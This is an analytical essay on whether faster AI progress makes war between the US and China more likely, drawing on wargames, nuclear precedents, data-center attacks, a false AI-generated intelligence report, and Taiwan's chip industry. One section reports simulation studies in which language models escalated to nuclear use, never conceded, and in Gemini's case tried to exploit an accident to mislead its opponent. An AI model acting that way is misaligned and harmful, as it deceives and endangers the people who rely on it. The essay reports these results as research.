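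Games that ended well almost always involved cooperation between rivals. Gruetzemacher and colleagues came to think that the best outcomes often required an agreement guaranteeing each state's autonomy. Such an agreement is close to what Patell and Guest mean by restraint. But players found these agreements hard to reach, and deception was common even after they signed one.

The game's design influences all of these results. Players begin in conditions that resemble a race, so the game can't show whether states would race in the first place. One of its purposes is to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI. The moderator also decides some of the consequences. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. The American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced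 that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. That may well be true, but the players heard it from the moderator rather than discovering it through play.

Players may also be more willing to use force than real leaders would be. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, note that wargames give people a strong bias toward action. Players have set aside time for the game and want something to happen, and nobody dies if their decisions go badly.

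Gruetzemacher and colleagues say running the games has made them much more worried about a military conflict over AI. Their view deserves some weight, since they have watched many people struggle with the same problem. But the rules stayed largely the same, so an assumption that made conflict too likely would have done so in all 43 games.

RAND has run a larger set of exercises on crises involving AGI. Rich Girven reports that his team held 52 two-hour sessions, using nine scenarios, with policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders. Players spent more than 1,400 hours in total, which suggests about 13 people per session on average.

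RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports that players in one scenario, Two Moonshots, discussed what would happen if China reached AGI before any American company. They often wanted to help American companies go faster by investing more, relaxing energy regulations or giving them access to sensitive and even classified data. Some options would have helped American AI but could have made a crisis with China less stable. How seriously players considered these options depended on the kind of advantage they expected the first state to reach AGI to have. They also wanted the government to be able to tell quickly whether such an advantage would last.

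This fits Burdette and Demelash's view that leaders' expectations about AGI affect the risk of an attack. But it is better evidence that fear of a rival leads to acceleration than that acceleration leads to war.

Players can also misread each other badly. *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* (Swaine, 2026) describes a closed-door crisis simulation in which the American team thought it was signaling restraint, but the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. MAIM would require governments to recognize an act of sabotage as a limited warning, which seems at least as easy to misread as the American team's signals. But one simulation can't establish how often such mistakes would happen.

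The Republic of Agora (2024) carries a report on Taiwan war games, in seven of which the teams playing China recommended using nuclear weapons. The report warns against inferring the probability of nuclear use from this. Games are more useful for finding out which arguments persuade people and which options they overlook.

To learn whether faster AI makes war more likely, researchers would have to run the same game at two speeds and compare how often players attacked. Suppose players would attack in 10 percent of slow games and 20 percent of fast ones. Researchers would need about 200 games at each speed to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. *Intelligence Rising* was played only 43 times in almost four years.

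### Language models in nuclear crises

Language models can play hundreds of games without rest or payment. Their behavior also matters because defense ministries are considering them as advisers. If a model tends to escalate, a government that relies on its advice could end up in a war it might otherwise have avoided.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) summarizes two studies from 2024 that suggested this was a real danger. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate in simple conflict scenarios. Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and small differences in how the scenario was framed strongly affected the models' behavior.

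Payne, of King's College London, had three newer models play against each other: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each played six games against each rival and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The models played the leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers in crises such as a contest over resources or a threat to a regime's survival.

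In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced what it intended to do, and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the software replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, to simulate an accident or an unauthorized attack. Only the side whose choice was replaced knew about it.

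All three models were quick to threaten nuclear war, and they often used tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for military targets in the area of fighting. They rarely went as far as all-out nuclear war. The table gives the share of games in which each model reached a given level:

| Model | Nuclear signaling | Use of tactical nuclear weapons | Threat of a strategic nuclear strike | All-out nuclear war |
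|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

These percentages seem to rest on only 14 appearances per model, counting a model's game against itself as two, so a single appearance changes a figure by about seven points. Only one of the three cases of all-out nuclear war was deliberate. Gemini chose it by the fourth turn of a game about fear of a first strike. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a very aggressive option, and a simulated accident escalated it to all-out war.

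At least one accident occurred in 86 percent of games, and some models tried to exploit their own accidents. After one, Gemini reasoned that its opponent now probably overestimated its willingness to take risks, and decided to use this to keep the territory it had gained. A real government that launched something by mistake might try hard to explain itself, but it might also be tempted to exploit the mistake, as Gemini did.

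#### The effect of a deadline

GPT-5.2 played far more aggressively when it had a deadline. In the nine games without one, it played so cautiously that it lost every game against the other models, and it used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its appearances. In the 12 games with a deadline, it used them every time and won 75 percent of its games against the others. Claude and Gemini had come to predict restraint from it, and sometimes failed to predict its attack.

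This is perhaps the closest any of these simulations comes to addressing the speed of AI progress. A government that thought its rival would have superintelligence by next summer would have a deadline to act, and might never get another chance after it. If faster progress led more governments to think this way, it could make them more dangerous.

But the effect varied by model, and Claude's typical peak escalation was equally high with and without a deadline. Payne also notes that the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios could explain some of the change. A deadline also isn't the same as fast progress. A state in a slow race would face a deadline if it expected to lose on a known date, and a state in a fast race might not know when the race would end.

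#### Why the models never gave way

Eight of the available options were concessions, ranging from a minimal one to complete surrender. No model chose any of them in any game, even when losing badly. Nuclear threats usually didn't make opponents back down either. Opponents de-escalated only 25 percent of the time after a move at the nuclear level, and only 18 percent of the time after the use of tactical nuclear weapons.

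In bargaining theory, states avoid war by making concessions, so a world of leaders like these would be extremely dangerous. But the games' design may have discouraged concessions, because every game had a winner and territory counted toward victory. A real government can accept a bad settlement and still govern its country afterward.

The games about a rising and a declining power are probably weak evidence for bargaining theory. In every one of them, Payne found models reasoning that they should act before the balance of power changed, as the theory predicts. But Claude's reasoning in one game mentions an explicit statement in the scenario that the opportunity might not come again, so the models may only have been following their instructions. They had probably also learned the theory of preventive war from their training text, which makes their reasoning poor independent evidence that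 the theory is true.

League and Dawson got a different result when they changed the game. They put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, with a long-standing border dispute. At first the players set their own goals, and they avoided war, though they carried out nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. Finally, League and Dawson told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

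League and Dawson contrast this with Payne's games, in which they say tactical nuclear use occurred 95 percent of the time. At least one side may have used such a weapon in that share of games, but the 95 percent in Payne's summary of the overall results is the share in which both sides made nuclear signals.

Researchers have offered at least two explanations for why the models escalate. League and Dawson report that Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie blame the training text, which contains a lot of writing about coercion and nuclear strategy and much less about how to calm a crisis. League and Dawson suspect that the goals of the game matter more, but they ran each version only a few times. Their players could also propose any move, whereas Payne's had to choose from a menu, and League and Dawson say they don't know which difference mattered.

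Researchers could find out by changing one feature at a time and running each version many times. They could also test models in situations other than a crisis, as *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) does with proliferation and arms control. If goals were the main cause, a military could make its AI advisers safer by choosing their goals carefully, whereas if the cause was training, the developer would have to fix the problem.

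Experiments of this kind, even perfect ones, would be better evidence about language models than about presidents and generals, so they are most relevant to the risk that states adopt military AI in haste. Someone who tested GPT-5.2 only in games without a deadline would have missed how aggressive it became with one. A military would need many tests under varied conditions to find a problem like this, and it might skip them if it thought a rival was about to deploy first.

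## The record: what states have done to rival programmes and data centers

The players in a simulation lose nothing if they start a war, so it helps to look at what real leaders have done when a rival's technology frightened them. No state is publicly known to have attacked a rival's AI program to keep it from getting too far ahead. The nearest precedents are attacks on nuclear programs, where the attackers feared what a rival would be able to do later.

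### Attacks on nuclear programs

The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, counts more than a dozen attacks since 1941 on nuclear facilities in countries that had no nuclear weapons. Most came during wars that were already under way. These are the main cases in the survey, along with one attack on a country that did have nuclear weapons:

| Year | Attacker | Target | Setting | Immediate effect |
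|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1942–44 | Britain and its allies | Heavy water plant in German-occupied Norway | World War II | First raid failed; bombing in 1943 cost Germany a few months of production |
| 1980 | Iran | Osirak reactor, Iraq | Iran–Iraq War | Minor damage |
| 1981 | Israel | Osirak reactor, Iraq | Surprise raid | Destroyed the reactor |
| From 1984 | Iraq | Bushehr power plant, Iran | Iran–Iraq War | Varying damage over several raids |
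| 1991 | United States | Many sites in Iraq | Gulf War | Heavy damage to some sites; many bombs missed |
| 1991 | Iraq | Dimona, Israel (nuclear-armed) | Gulf War | Missiles missed |
| 1993 | United States | Enrichment plant, Iraq | Dispute over inspections | Set back one method of enrichment |
| 2007 | Israel | Al Kibar reactor, Syria | Surprise raid | Heavy damage; Syria bulldozed the rest |

The raid on Osirak is the best-known preventive attack. France had supplied the reactor for peaceful purposes, and it was subject to international inspections, but Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, believed it would give Saddam Hussein several atomic bombs. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. It destroyed the reactor, but Iraq didn't give up. Ten years later, American bombers missed some Iraqi nuclear facilities because the United States didn't know where they were, or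 that they existed.

Iran's nuclear program has faced sabotage and bombing. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, made centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant spin at damaging speeds while the operators saw normal readings. It probably ruined about a thousand centrifuges, which Iran replaced. Most experts attribute the worm to the United States and Israel. In June 2025 Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites and killed several nuclear scientists, and American bombers joined the attack nine days later. Iran fired missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar before a ceasefire ended the fighting after 12 days. An early American intelligence assessment estimated that the strikes had delayed Iran's program by a few months, whereas the Pentagon later estimated up to two years. In February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again.

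Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts against Iran. Stuxnet supports their case in one way, because it did real damage without starting a war. But it didn't stop Iran's nuclear program, and the United States and Israel, which most experts hold responsible for it, later bombed Iran. The 2026 war can't simply be blamed on the earlier attacks, but they clearly hadn't settled the dispute.

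### What predicted an attack

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps looked for patterns in all the cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. Including the plans that leaders dropped is useful because attacks are rare, and a list of attacks alone would omit most of the times when leaders were worried enough to consider one.

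They found that states were more likely to attack if they thought the other country might use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively in other ways. According to Fuhrmann, this fear comes mainly from a history of violent conflict between the countries and from an authoritarian government in the country building the bomb. Israel bombed Iraq, which had fought it in two wars, but did not attack Algeria's nuclear plants. No democracy has suffered such an attack while it lacked nuclear weapons, although Australia, Britain, France and India all built a bomb or considered it. This may be partly because some of these democracies had no enemy both willing and able to attack them.

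In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Fuhrmann and Kreps also found that neither the prospect of military retaliation nor international condemnation deterred states from attacking. This seems to support the view that a frightened government would attack a rival's AI program whatever the consequences, but it doesn't show whether the threat of nuclear retaliation would deter such an attack, because the paper is about attacks on countries without nuclear weapons. Iraq could retaliate with missiles and conventional bombs, whereas China or the United States could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

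Some leaders held back because they feared the consequences. Indira Gandhi approved an attack on a Pakistani enrichment plant in the 1980s, then called it off at the last minute. Fuhrmann reports that Indian officials feared international condemnation. In 2007 George W. Bush refused an Israeli request to bomb the reactor in Syria because he thought the attack would be politically damaging, though easy to carry out. Israel bombed it instead. These cases show how much can depend on one leader's judgment, but they don't contradict the statistics, which describe what states tend to do.

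### Plans against nuclear powers

The American and Soviet plans to attack China's nuclear programme are closer to the AI case than the raid on Osirak is. In the early 1960s, President Kennedy seriously considered using force to keep China from getting the bomb. The options included using tactical nuclear weapons and sending Taiwanese saboteurs to destroy important plants. The United States decided against an attack, partly because of the military burden, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. During a border crisis in 1969, the Soviet Union seriously considered bombing Chinese nuclear facilities, even though China had nuclear weapons by then, but it didn't attack either.

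Kennedy thought a Chinese bomb might be intolerable, but his successors found that they could live with it, and an American president visited Beijing less than eight years after the Chinese test. Leaders who think a rival's superintelligence might be intolerable could also be wrong, though they would have less experience to guide them than Kennedy, who knew what a nuclear weapon could do.

Nine countries have nuclear weapons today. Fuhrmann's survey includes no attack on any of them before they had the bomb, although rivals seriously considered attacking five: China, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea. This is partly a selection effect, since a country whose program has been wrecked is less likely to end up with a bomb. It also fits Fuhrmann's point that potential attackers consider whether an attack would work. Iraq and Syria were not close to a weapon, and each had one crucial facility,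 so Israel had to destroy only one target in each country.

It is harder to say what nuclear powers would do to each other. In the 1950s some influential Americans called for a preventive attack on the Soviet Union, and in 1969 the Soviet Union considered one on China. Neither attack happened, but two cases are too few to show that such attacks are unlikely. Even if the chance of an attack had been 50 percent each time, there would have been a one in four chance that neither happened.

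#### The Cuban missile crisis

Governments have risked nuclear war over a change in the balance of power without attacking anyone. In October 1962, American spy planes photographed missile sites the Soviet Union was secretly building in Cuba. The Soviet Union had few missiles that could reach the United States from its own territory, and shorter-range missiles in Cuba could partly make up for this. Kennedy's advisers discussed bombing the sites and invading the island. Kennedy chose a naval blockade, and reportedly said later that the chance of war had been between one in three and even. Gavin (2020), in *How Dangerous?*, suggests that the crisis was arguably the last real threat of thermonuclear war.

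The Cuban missile crisis is evidence that nuclear powers will sometimes risk war over a rival's technology. Kennedy's defense secretary, Robert McNamara, doubted that the missiles changed the military balance much. Kennedy still thought he couldn't let them stay, partly because of how it would look to the rest of the world. An AI lead that engineers considered modest could alarm a president in the same way.

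However, the United States used the blockade to gain time for a bargain. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, withdrew the missiles, and Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. The bargain was possible because both sides had something to give up, and because American planes could photograph the Soviet missiles leaving. A similar agreement about AI would be harder to check, because a country could shut down a data center in full view of satellites and still keep a copy of the model it had trained there.

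Secrecy also seems to have mattered more than speed. The United States had put its missiles in Turkey openly, and the Soviet Union resented them but didn't immediately provoke a crisis to get them out. The Soviet Union was the weaker side when it made the dangerous move in Cuba. A country that fell behind in AI might likewise leave its rival's data centers alone and try to restore the balance with some other military gamble.

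### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Nuclear and AI programs both depend on large, expensive facilities that rivals can find and damage. Both also have peaceful uses, but these may not protect them. Osirak was officially a civilian reactor and Bushehr was being built to produce electricity, yet both were attacked. In both cases, an attacker has to act on a forecast, because it could be too late by the time there is proof. The nuclear record broadly fits RAND's framework, particularly the idea that states consider how much an attack would achieve and what they would lose by it.

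The comparison is weaker on what an attack could achieve. Enriched uranium has to be made in a physical plant, whereas a company can copy a trained model to another building in hours. The United States and China also have many large data centers, so their AI programs would be harder to disable than Iraq's or Syria's nuclear program was. Iran is a better comparison because it had several important nuclear sites, and Israeli and American air strikes in June 2025 didn't end its program.

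States also had clearer grounds for complaint about nuclear programs. Most countries have promised by treaty not to build nuclear weapons, and international inspectors check whether they comply. A government that attacks a nuclear program can at least argue that the other side broke the rules. No comparable treaty bans building AGI, and companies selling ordinary products do most of the work. Fewer governments would probably accept an attack on these companies as justified. That could deter an attack, or make the victim more determined to retaliate if one happened.

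If Fuhrmann and Kreps's results carried over to AI, they would suggest that China is more likely than the United States to be attacked, because its government is authoritarian. China was also the weaker attacker in the strike simulations. But the United States is ahead in AI, and most discussion is about whether China would attack first to catch up. The nuclear record doesn't show which of these factors matters more.

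The nuclear record gives mixed evidence about speed. A slow program gives its enemies more time to plan an attack and wait for a good opportunity. Iran's program lasted for decades, and its enemies damaged it repeatedly and by different means. This fits Kreps's fear of a long and ambiguous approach to AGI. But a slow program also leaves more time to negotiate. In 1994 the United States was prepared to risk war with North Korea over its nuclear program, and the two countries reached an agreement instead. The agreement later collapsed and North Korea got the bomb, but the two countries did not go to war over it.

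### Iranian drones and Amazon's data centers

Iran attacked data centers in March 2026, but not to stop a frontier AI project. The United States and Israel had just gone to war with Iran, which was retaliating against targets around the Persian Gulf. Before sunrise on March 1, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, according to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the British defense think tank RUSI. Debris from a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain.

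DefenseScoop's *Commercial data centers emerge as targets in modern warfare* quotes Amazon as saying that the strikes damaged the buildings and cut off power, and that firefighting caused water damage in some places. Banking, payment and consumer services in the region stopped working properly. Amazon advised customers to move their work to data centers elsewhere. It didn't directly answer when DefenseScoop asked whether the three sites held American military data or whether anyone had been hurt.

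Iran's Revolutionary Guard told state media that the attacks were meant to identify the data centers' role in supporting enemy military and intelligence operations. RUSI thinks it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether American or Israeli forces were using these sites. It suggests that Iran may also have wanted to scare off investors, put pressure on America's Gulf allies and disrupt daily life. The Iranian news agency Tasnim later published a list of what the Revolutionary Guard considered legitimate targets, including the offices and infrastructure of Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Nvidia.

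Iran had no frontier AI project of its own to protect, and its stated reason had nothing to do with AGI. The attacks are therefore very weak evidence that a state would start a war to prevent a rival from building superintelligence. But they may make it easier to imagine bombing a data center. Wildeford and Delaney had pointed out that most people would consider this outrageous. RUSI expects other states to follow Iran's example.

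Iran used cheap drones, so a state doesn't need an advanced air force to attack a poorly defended data center within range. Neither China nor the United States could reach most of the other's data centers as easily as Iran reached the Gulf, although American companies are putting more of their computing power in countries closer to potential enemies. Amazon's customers could move much of their work elsewhere, which fits the strike simulations, where destroying a few data centers gains little time. But training a frontier model would be harder to move than a banking service, because it needs many advanced chips working together.

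Military use of commercial data centers is probably a more immediate reason to attack them than superintelligence is. RUSI notes that Ukraine's battlefield management system runs on a public cloud, and that Amazon hosts Maven, the American military's AI system for handling intelligence and choosing targets. A data center with both civilian and military users can be a lawful target if the military benefit of destroying it outweighs the harm to civilians, but an attacker usually can't tell who is using it.

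This could make an ordinary war harder to contain. If China bombed an American data center during a fight over Taiwan, Washington might not know whether Beijing wanted to disrupt military communications or cripple American AI. It might respond much more strongly if it believed AI was the target. Faster AI could increase this danger by making the same data centers more important to both the economy and the armed forces.

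### A false report about a Chinese ship

During the same war, a mistake involving AI nearly led the US military to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the incident for CNN in September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. That spring, an intelligence report had circulated saying that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program.

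According to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), which describes CNN's findings, an analyst at Special Operations Command gave a chatbot information about a Chinese ship's cargo. The chatbot combined public sources with secret intercepted communications and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the result as a standard intelligence report, and sent it out. Officers were used to trusting reports in this format. By the time anyone discovered the error, military aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board.

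Accounts differ on how this happened. According to Ynet, officials decided to examine the report more closely shortly before the operation. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* reports that an analyst at Special Operations Command found that AI had generated it. CNN couldn't establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product.

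One of CNN's anonymous sources said the report "almost started a war", which may be an exaggeration. In 1993 the United States wrongly accused another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. After a standoff of several weeks, inspectors searched the ship in a Saudi port and found none. China was furious, but the two countries did not fight. Boarding a ship by force during a war would have been more dangerous, especially if the crew had resisted or someone had been killed. Even then, both governments would have had strong reasons to keep the incident from escalating.

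The American government has said little in public. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific, which had supplied the original information, didn't respond to CNN. US Central Command, which oversees American forces in the Middle East, didn't immediately comment either, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) reports that three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked the defense secretary and the director of national intelligence to let inspectors general investigate. Their letter also mentions an American strike in Minab, Iran, in which an AI targeting system reportedly relied on outdated geographical data.

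#### Was haste to blame?

There is some evidence that haste in adopting AI contributed to the mistake. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth released a strategy to speed up the military's use of AI. It aimed to give leading models to all three million of the department's military and civilian staff, and Hegseth promised to remove bureaucratic barriers. The Jerusalem Post, citing several officials, reports that parts of the government were using different tools under different safety standards. Officials defended the rapid adoption partly by saying that the United States must not be behind if it had to fight China, which is the kind of reasoning that people who worry about an AI race expect.

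The pressure to act quickly may also have left less time for checking. GZERO Media (2026) reports Katrina Manson's finding that language models had increased the number of targets Maven could process from about 1,000 to 5,000 a day. Commanders still make the final decisions, but Manson says the process has become so fast that they are increasingly less able to verify information.

But people can trust a chatbot too much even when nobody is hurrying them. Defense One (2026) reports that researchers at the Wharton business school found that people who use language models spend less and less time checking the results, and rely on the AI even when they know it is wrong. The analyst might have made the same mistake with a tool the military had spent years introducing, unless the training or rules that came with it had required someone to check the source material. The *Yinhe* incident shows that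 intelligence agencies can also make such mistakes without AI.

Haste probably made the error more likely, but we can't tell how much. An investigation would have to establish which chatbot the analyst used, whether anyone had tested it for this purpose, and whether the analyst skipped a required check. Biddle's *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (The Intercept, 2026) emphasizes that the AI did its damage while a person was directly supervising it, which matters for proposals to keep humans in charge. Human review eventually prevented the boarding, but only after someone had already approved the false report.

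The incident's implications for the speed of frontier AI development are even less clear. If companies had developed their models more slowly and the Pentagon had been just as eager to use them, the analyst might have had a worse chatbot. Better models may make fewer errors, but people may also check them less and use them for more important decisions. The case is evidence about hasty adoption, and slower AI development would have helped only if it had made the military less hasty in adopting the models.

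### Advice to prepare for an attack, and talks to avoid one

Some American strategists want the government to prepare for the possibility of stopping a Chinese AGI project. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, presents Jacob Stokes as one of them, based on his August 2026 CNAS report. In the passages Wilkins quotes, Stokes says a country that was behind could sabotage its rival's AGI by hacking or physical infiltration, and that hacking might not provoke large-scale retaliation. Stokes also notes that conventional weapons could destroy data centers.

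The report's recommendations are more cautious than the headline. CNAS doesn't recommend bombing China's data centers, and the exercise it proposes could convince officials that an attack would be a mistake. The report suggests preparing to steal or reverse engineer AGI if China gets it first, which would give the United States an alternative to attacking. It also recommends diplomatic talks with China about AGI.

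The *South China Morning Post* also covered the report, so Chinese officials could easily have learned that a well-connected American think tank was discussing how to stop China's AI program. A think tank doesn't speak for the government, and a discussion is far from a plan, but Chinese officials may not make these distinctions. If Chinese leaders came to believe that the United States was preparing an attack, they would have more reason to hide and protect their AI work, and American intelligence might then find the secrecy suspicious.

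The two governments have begun to talk. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further discussions, according to CNAS. Xi made a state visit to Washington in September, soon after CNN's report about the ship. The Straits Times' *US v China* (2026), an opinion piece, called the visit an opportunity to agree on serious safeguards. That month, Axios reported that the United States had announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents.

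Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some joint guardrails were necessary but didn't explain what these would be (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). According to the Chinese account, AI should always remain under human control. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such commitment in the written statements released after the talks.

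In a case like that of the Chinese ship, a working channel for incidents could let American officials ask about the cargo before sending armed men to seize it, though they might not believe the answer. Feng (2026), in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, quotes Shen Yi, a professor at Fudan University, who argues that the two countries could set up ways to manage such crises without sharing algorithms or military models. The article appeared in the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which at least suggests that the idea is acceptable in Beijing. The hotline between Washington and Moscow is a good precedent. They set it up in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis showed how slowly their messages traveled.

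A hotline is less useful if one government correctly believes that the other is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, because better communication can clear up a mistake about a ship's cargo but can't make a promise about future power binding. The two governments would need commitments that each could check, and the reported results of their talks don't include inspections of data centers or limits on frontier AI.

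## Taiwan's chip factories as a cause of war or a brake on it

Even if the United States and China agreed to inspect each other's data centers, they would still compete for chips. Most of the best ones come from Taiwan, which China claims and the United States might defend. Many people think the factories there help prevent war, because so many countries would suffer if production stopped. But a government that expected AI to decide the balance of power might want to keep the chips from its rival.

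### Who depends on Taiwan

Losing Taiwan's factories would cut the world's supply of the most advanced logic chips, which do calculations instead of storing data, by 62 percent, according to Bloomberg Economics (2026). It would cut the supply of less advanced logic chips by 31 percent. Both figures are based on 2024 production capacity. Taiwan's share of AI chips is probably higher than 62 percent, because Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of them.

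After an AI chip's processor is made, another plant has to join it to fast memory, a step called advanced packaging. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, holds about 60 percent of the capacity for TSMC's version of this process, as Hart reports in *TSMC's $265B Arizona Bet Reshapes Global AI Hardware Race* (2026). Taiwan's share of the world's packaging is hard to estimate, partly because crucial data on the chip supply chain isn't public, as Rhodium Group points out. Chips with processors made in Arizona still depend on Taiwan if they are packaged there.

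TSMC is moving some production to the United States. In July 2026 it added $100 billion to its investment there, bringing the total to $265 billion (Chuang, *Taiwan backs TSMC's US expansion while reaffirming advanced chip leadership at home*, 2026). Hart describes a plan for ten chip factories and two packaging plants in Arizona. Taiwan's government intends to keep the most advanced technology at home (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's most advanced technology to remain in Taiwan*, 2026), and its economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, thinks the United States is unlikely to match TSMC's capacity in Taiwan (Focus Taiwan, *U.S. unlikely to match TSMC's Taiwan production capacity*, 2026). Taiwanese officials have political reasons to play down the move, but it will take years. Bloomberg forecasts that losing Taiwan's chips would put up to 1.9 million of German carmakers' vehicles at risk in 2026 and still about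 a million in 2030, which gives a rough idea of the pace.

China depends on Taiwan less for AI than the United States does, mainly because American export controls stop TSMC from making leading-edge chips for China's largest technology companies. Those companies rely instead on Chinese foundries such as SMIC, whose best stable process is one to two generations behind TSMC's, according to Hart. Chinese AI companies have repeatedly named the shortage of compute as a core constraint, according to Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*. They get around the shortage partly by smuggling chips and renting data centers abroad. Rhodium thinks China can build data centers on an American scale only if it develops a complete chip supply chain of its own.

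Outside AI, China still depends heavily on Taiwan for chips. Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo buy phone chips from Qualcomm and MediaTek, and TSMC makes most of them. Huawei would suffer less if that supply stopped, because it has built up its own suppliers.

### The silicon shield

The "silicon shield" is the protection that Taiwan gets from its chip industry. The idea, as the Casimir Pulaski Foundation's *180 kilometers that shape the global economy* explains it, is that a war would disrupt technology supply chains so badly that the major powers have strong incentives to prevent one. China might hold back because it would lose the chips too, or because it expects the United States to fight for them.

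Faster AI probably raises America's stake in Taiwan's chip factories more than China's, since American companies buy most of the AI chips. The consultancy Continuum Economics expects President Trump's friends in the technology industry to warn him that a Chinese takeover could cut off advanced chips and end America's lead in AI. If Beijing expects these warnings to persuade him, it has more reason to fear American intervention.

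Taiwan's silicon shield could make war less likely, but it would make the war bigger, and possibly deadlier, if deterrence failed. Bloomberg expects that China would probably overwhelm Taiwan quickly if Taiwan fought alone, but that American intervention would lengthen and widen the fighting. Goldstein (2026), in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, warns that the shield could become a trap for the United States. A country that can't do without the chips might enter a war it would otherwise have avoided.

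#### Whether economic losses would stop Beijing

In *If China Attacks Taiwan* (Greitens, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a German Marshall Fund volume, Logan Wright and Charlie Vest think the economic cost would matter a lot to China in a limited operation, such as a partial blockade meant to send a political signal. China's exports are worth about 20 percent of its economic output and support about 13 percent of its jobs, and weak demand at home makes foreign customers more important. China would have to look ready to escalate to threaten Taiwan convincingly, while promising a quick return to normal to keep its customers.

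They argue that the cost would be a secondary consideration in a major war, because Beijing would start one only if it was already prepared to give up years of growth. They also expect financial markets to stay fairly calm until war looks inevitable, so the worst economic pressure might come too late to affect the decision.

Chinese officials talk about Taiwan as a question of sovereignty. In 2023 a foreign ministry spokesman called Taiwanese independence and peace in the strait "as irreconcilable as fire and water". A 2005 law sets out circumstances in which China might use force to prevent secession. *Lights Out* (Cancian, 2025) cites both, along with Lonnie Henley, a former American defense intelligence officer who thinks China won't attack as long as it believes unification is still possible without war. If it stops believing this, he expects it to attack despite the enormous harm it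 would suffer and any doubts about its armed forces.

Public statements are imperfect evidence of motives, since a government that wanted the chip factories would have little reason to admit it. But China's actions match its words, as it has used military displays to respond to political events. It tested missiles near Taiwan after the island's president visited the United States in 1995, long before AI chips mattered, and it held large exercises around the island after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited in 2022.

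Fear of economic damage doesn't always prevent wars, as the war with Iran recently showed. The war led to the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, and the International Monetary Fund warned of a possible global recession. Chatham House's *A Taiwan crisis would cause far more global economic damage* (2026) argues that a conflict over Taiwan would hurt the world economy much more. The prospect of a larger loss might deter war better, but the governments that went to war in the Gulf may have expected to avoid the damage, and Chinese leaders could make the same mistake.

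### Export controls and what China has left to lose

Export controls could weaken the shield by leaving China with fewer Taiwanese chips to lose. Suppose that without controls the United States adds 80 units of AI compute a year, 60 of them from Taiwan, and China adds 15, 10 of them from Taiwan. With controls, China adds only eight, but makes them all itself. A war then stops production in Taiwan:

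| | US compute added per year | Chinese compute added per year | US advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No controls, peace | 80 | 15 | 5.3 to 1 |
| No controls, war | 20 | 5 | 4 to 1 |
| Controls, peace | 80 | 8 | 10 to 1 |
| Controls, war | 20 | 8 | 2.5 to 1 |

In this example, the controls double the American advantage in peacetime but reduce it in a war. They would make a Chinese leader who cared only about the AI race much more tempted to stop production in Taiwan.

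The example exaggerates the temptation, because war would also damage China's own factories, which need foreign materials and equipment. Bloomberg assumes that Chinese manufacturers would face a 30 percent shortage of chips. If China's additions also fell by 30 percent, the American advantage would be about 3.6 to 1. Chinese leaders also care about much more than AI, and a war that improved their position in the race could still wreck their export industries.

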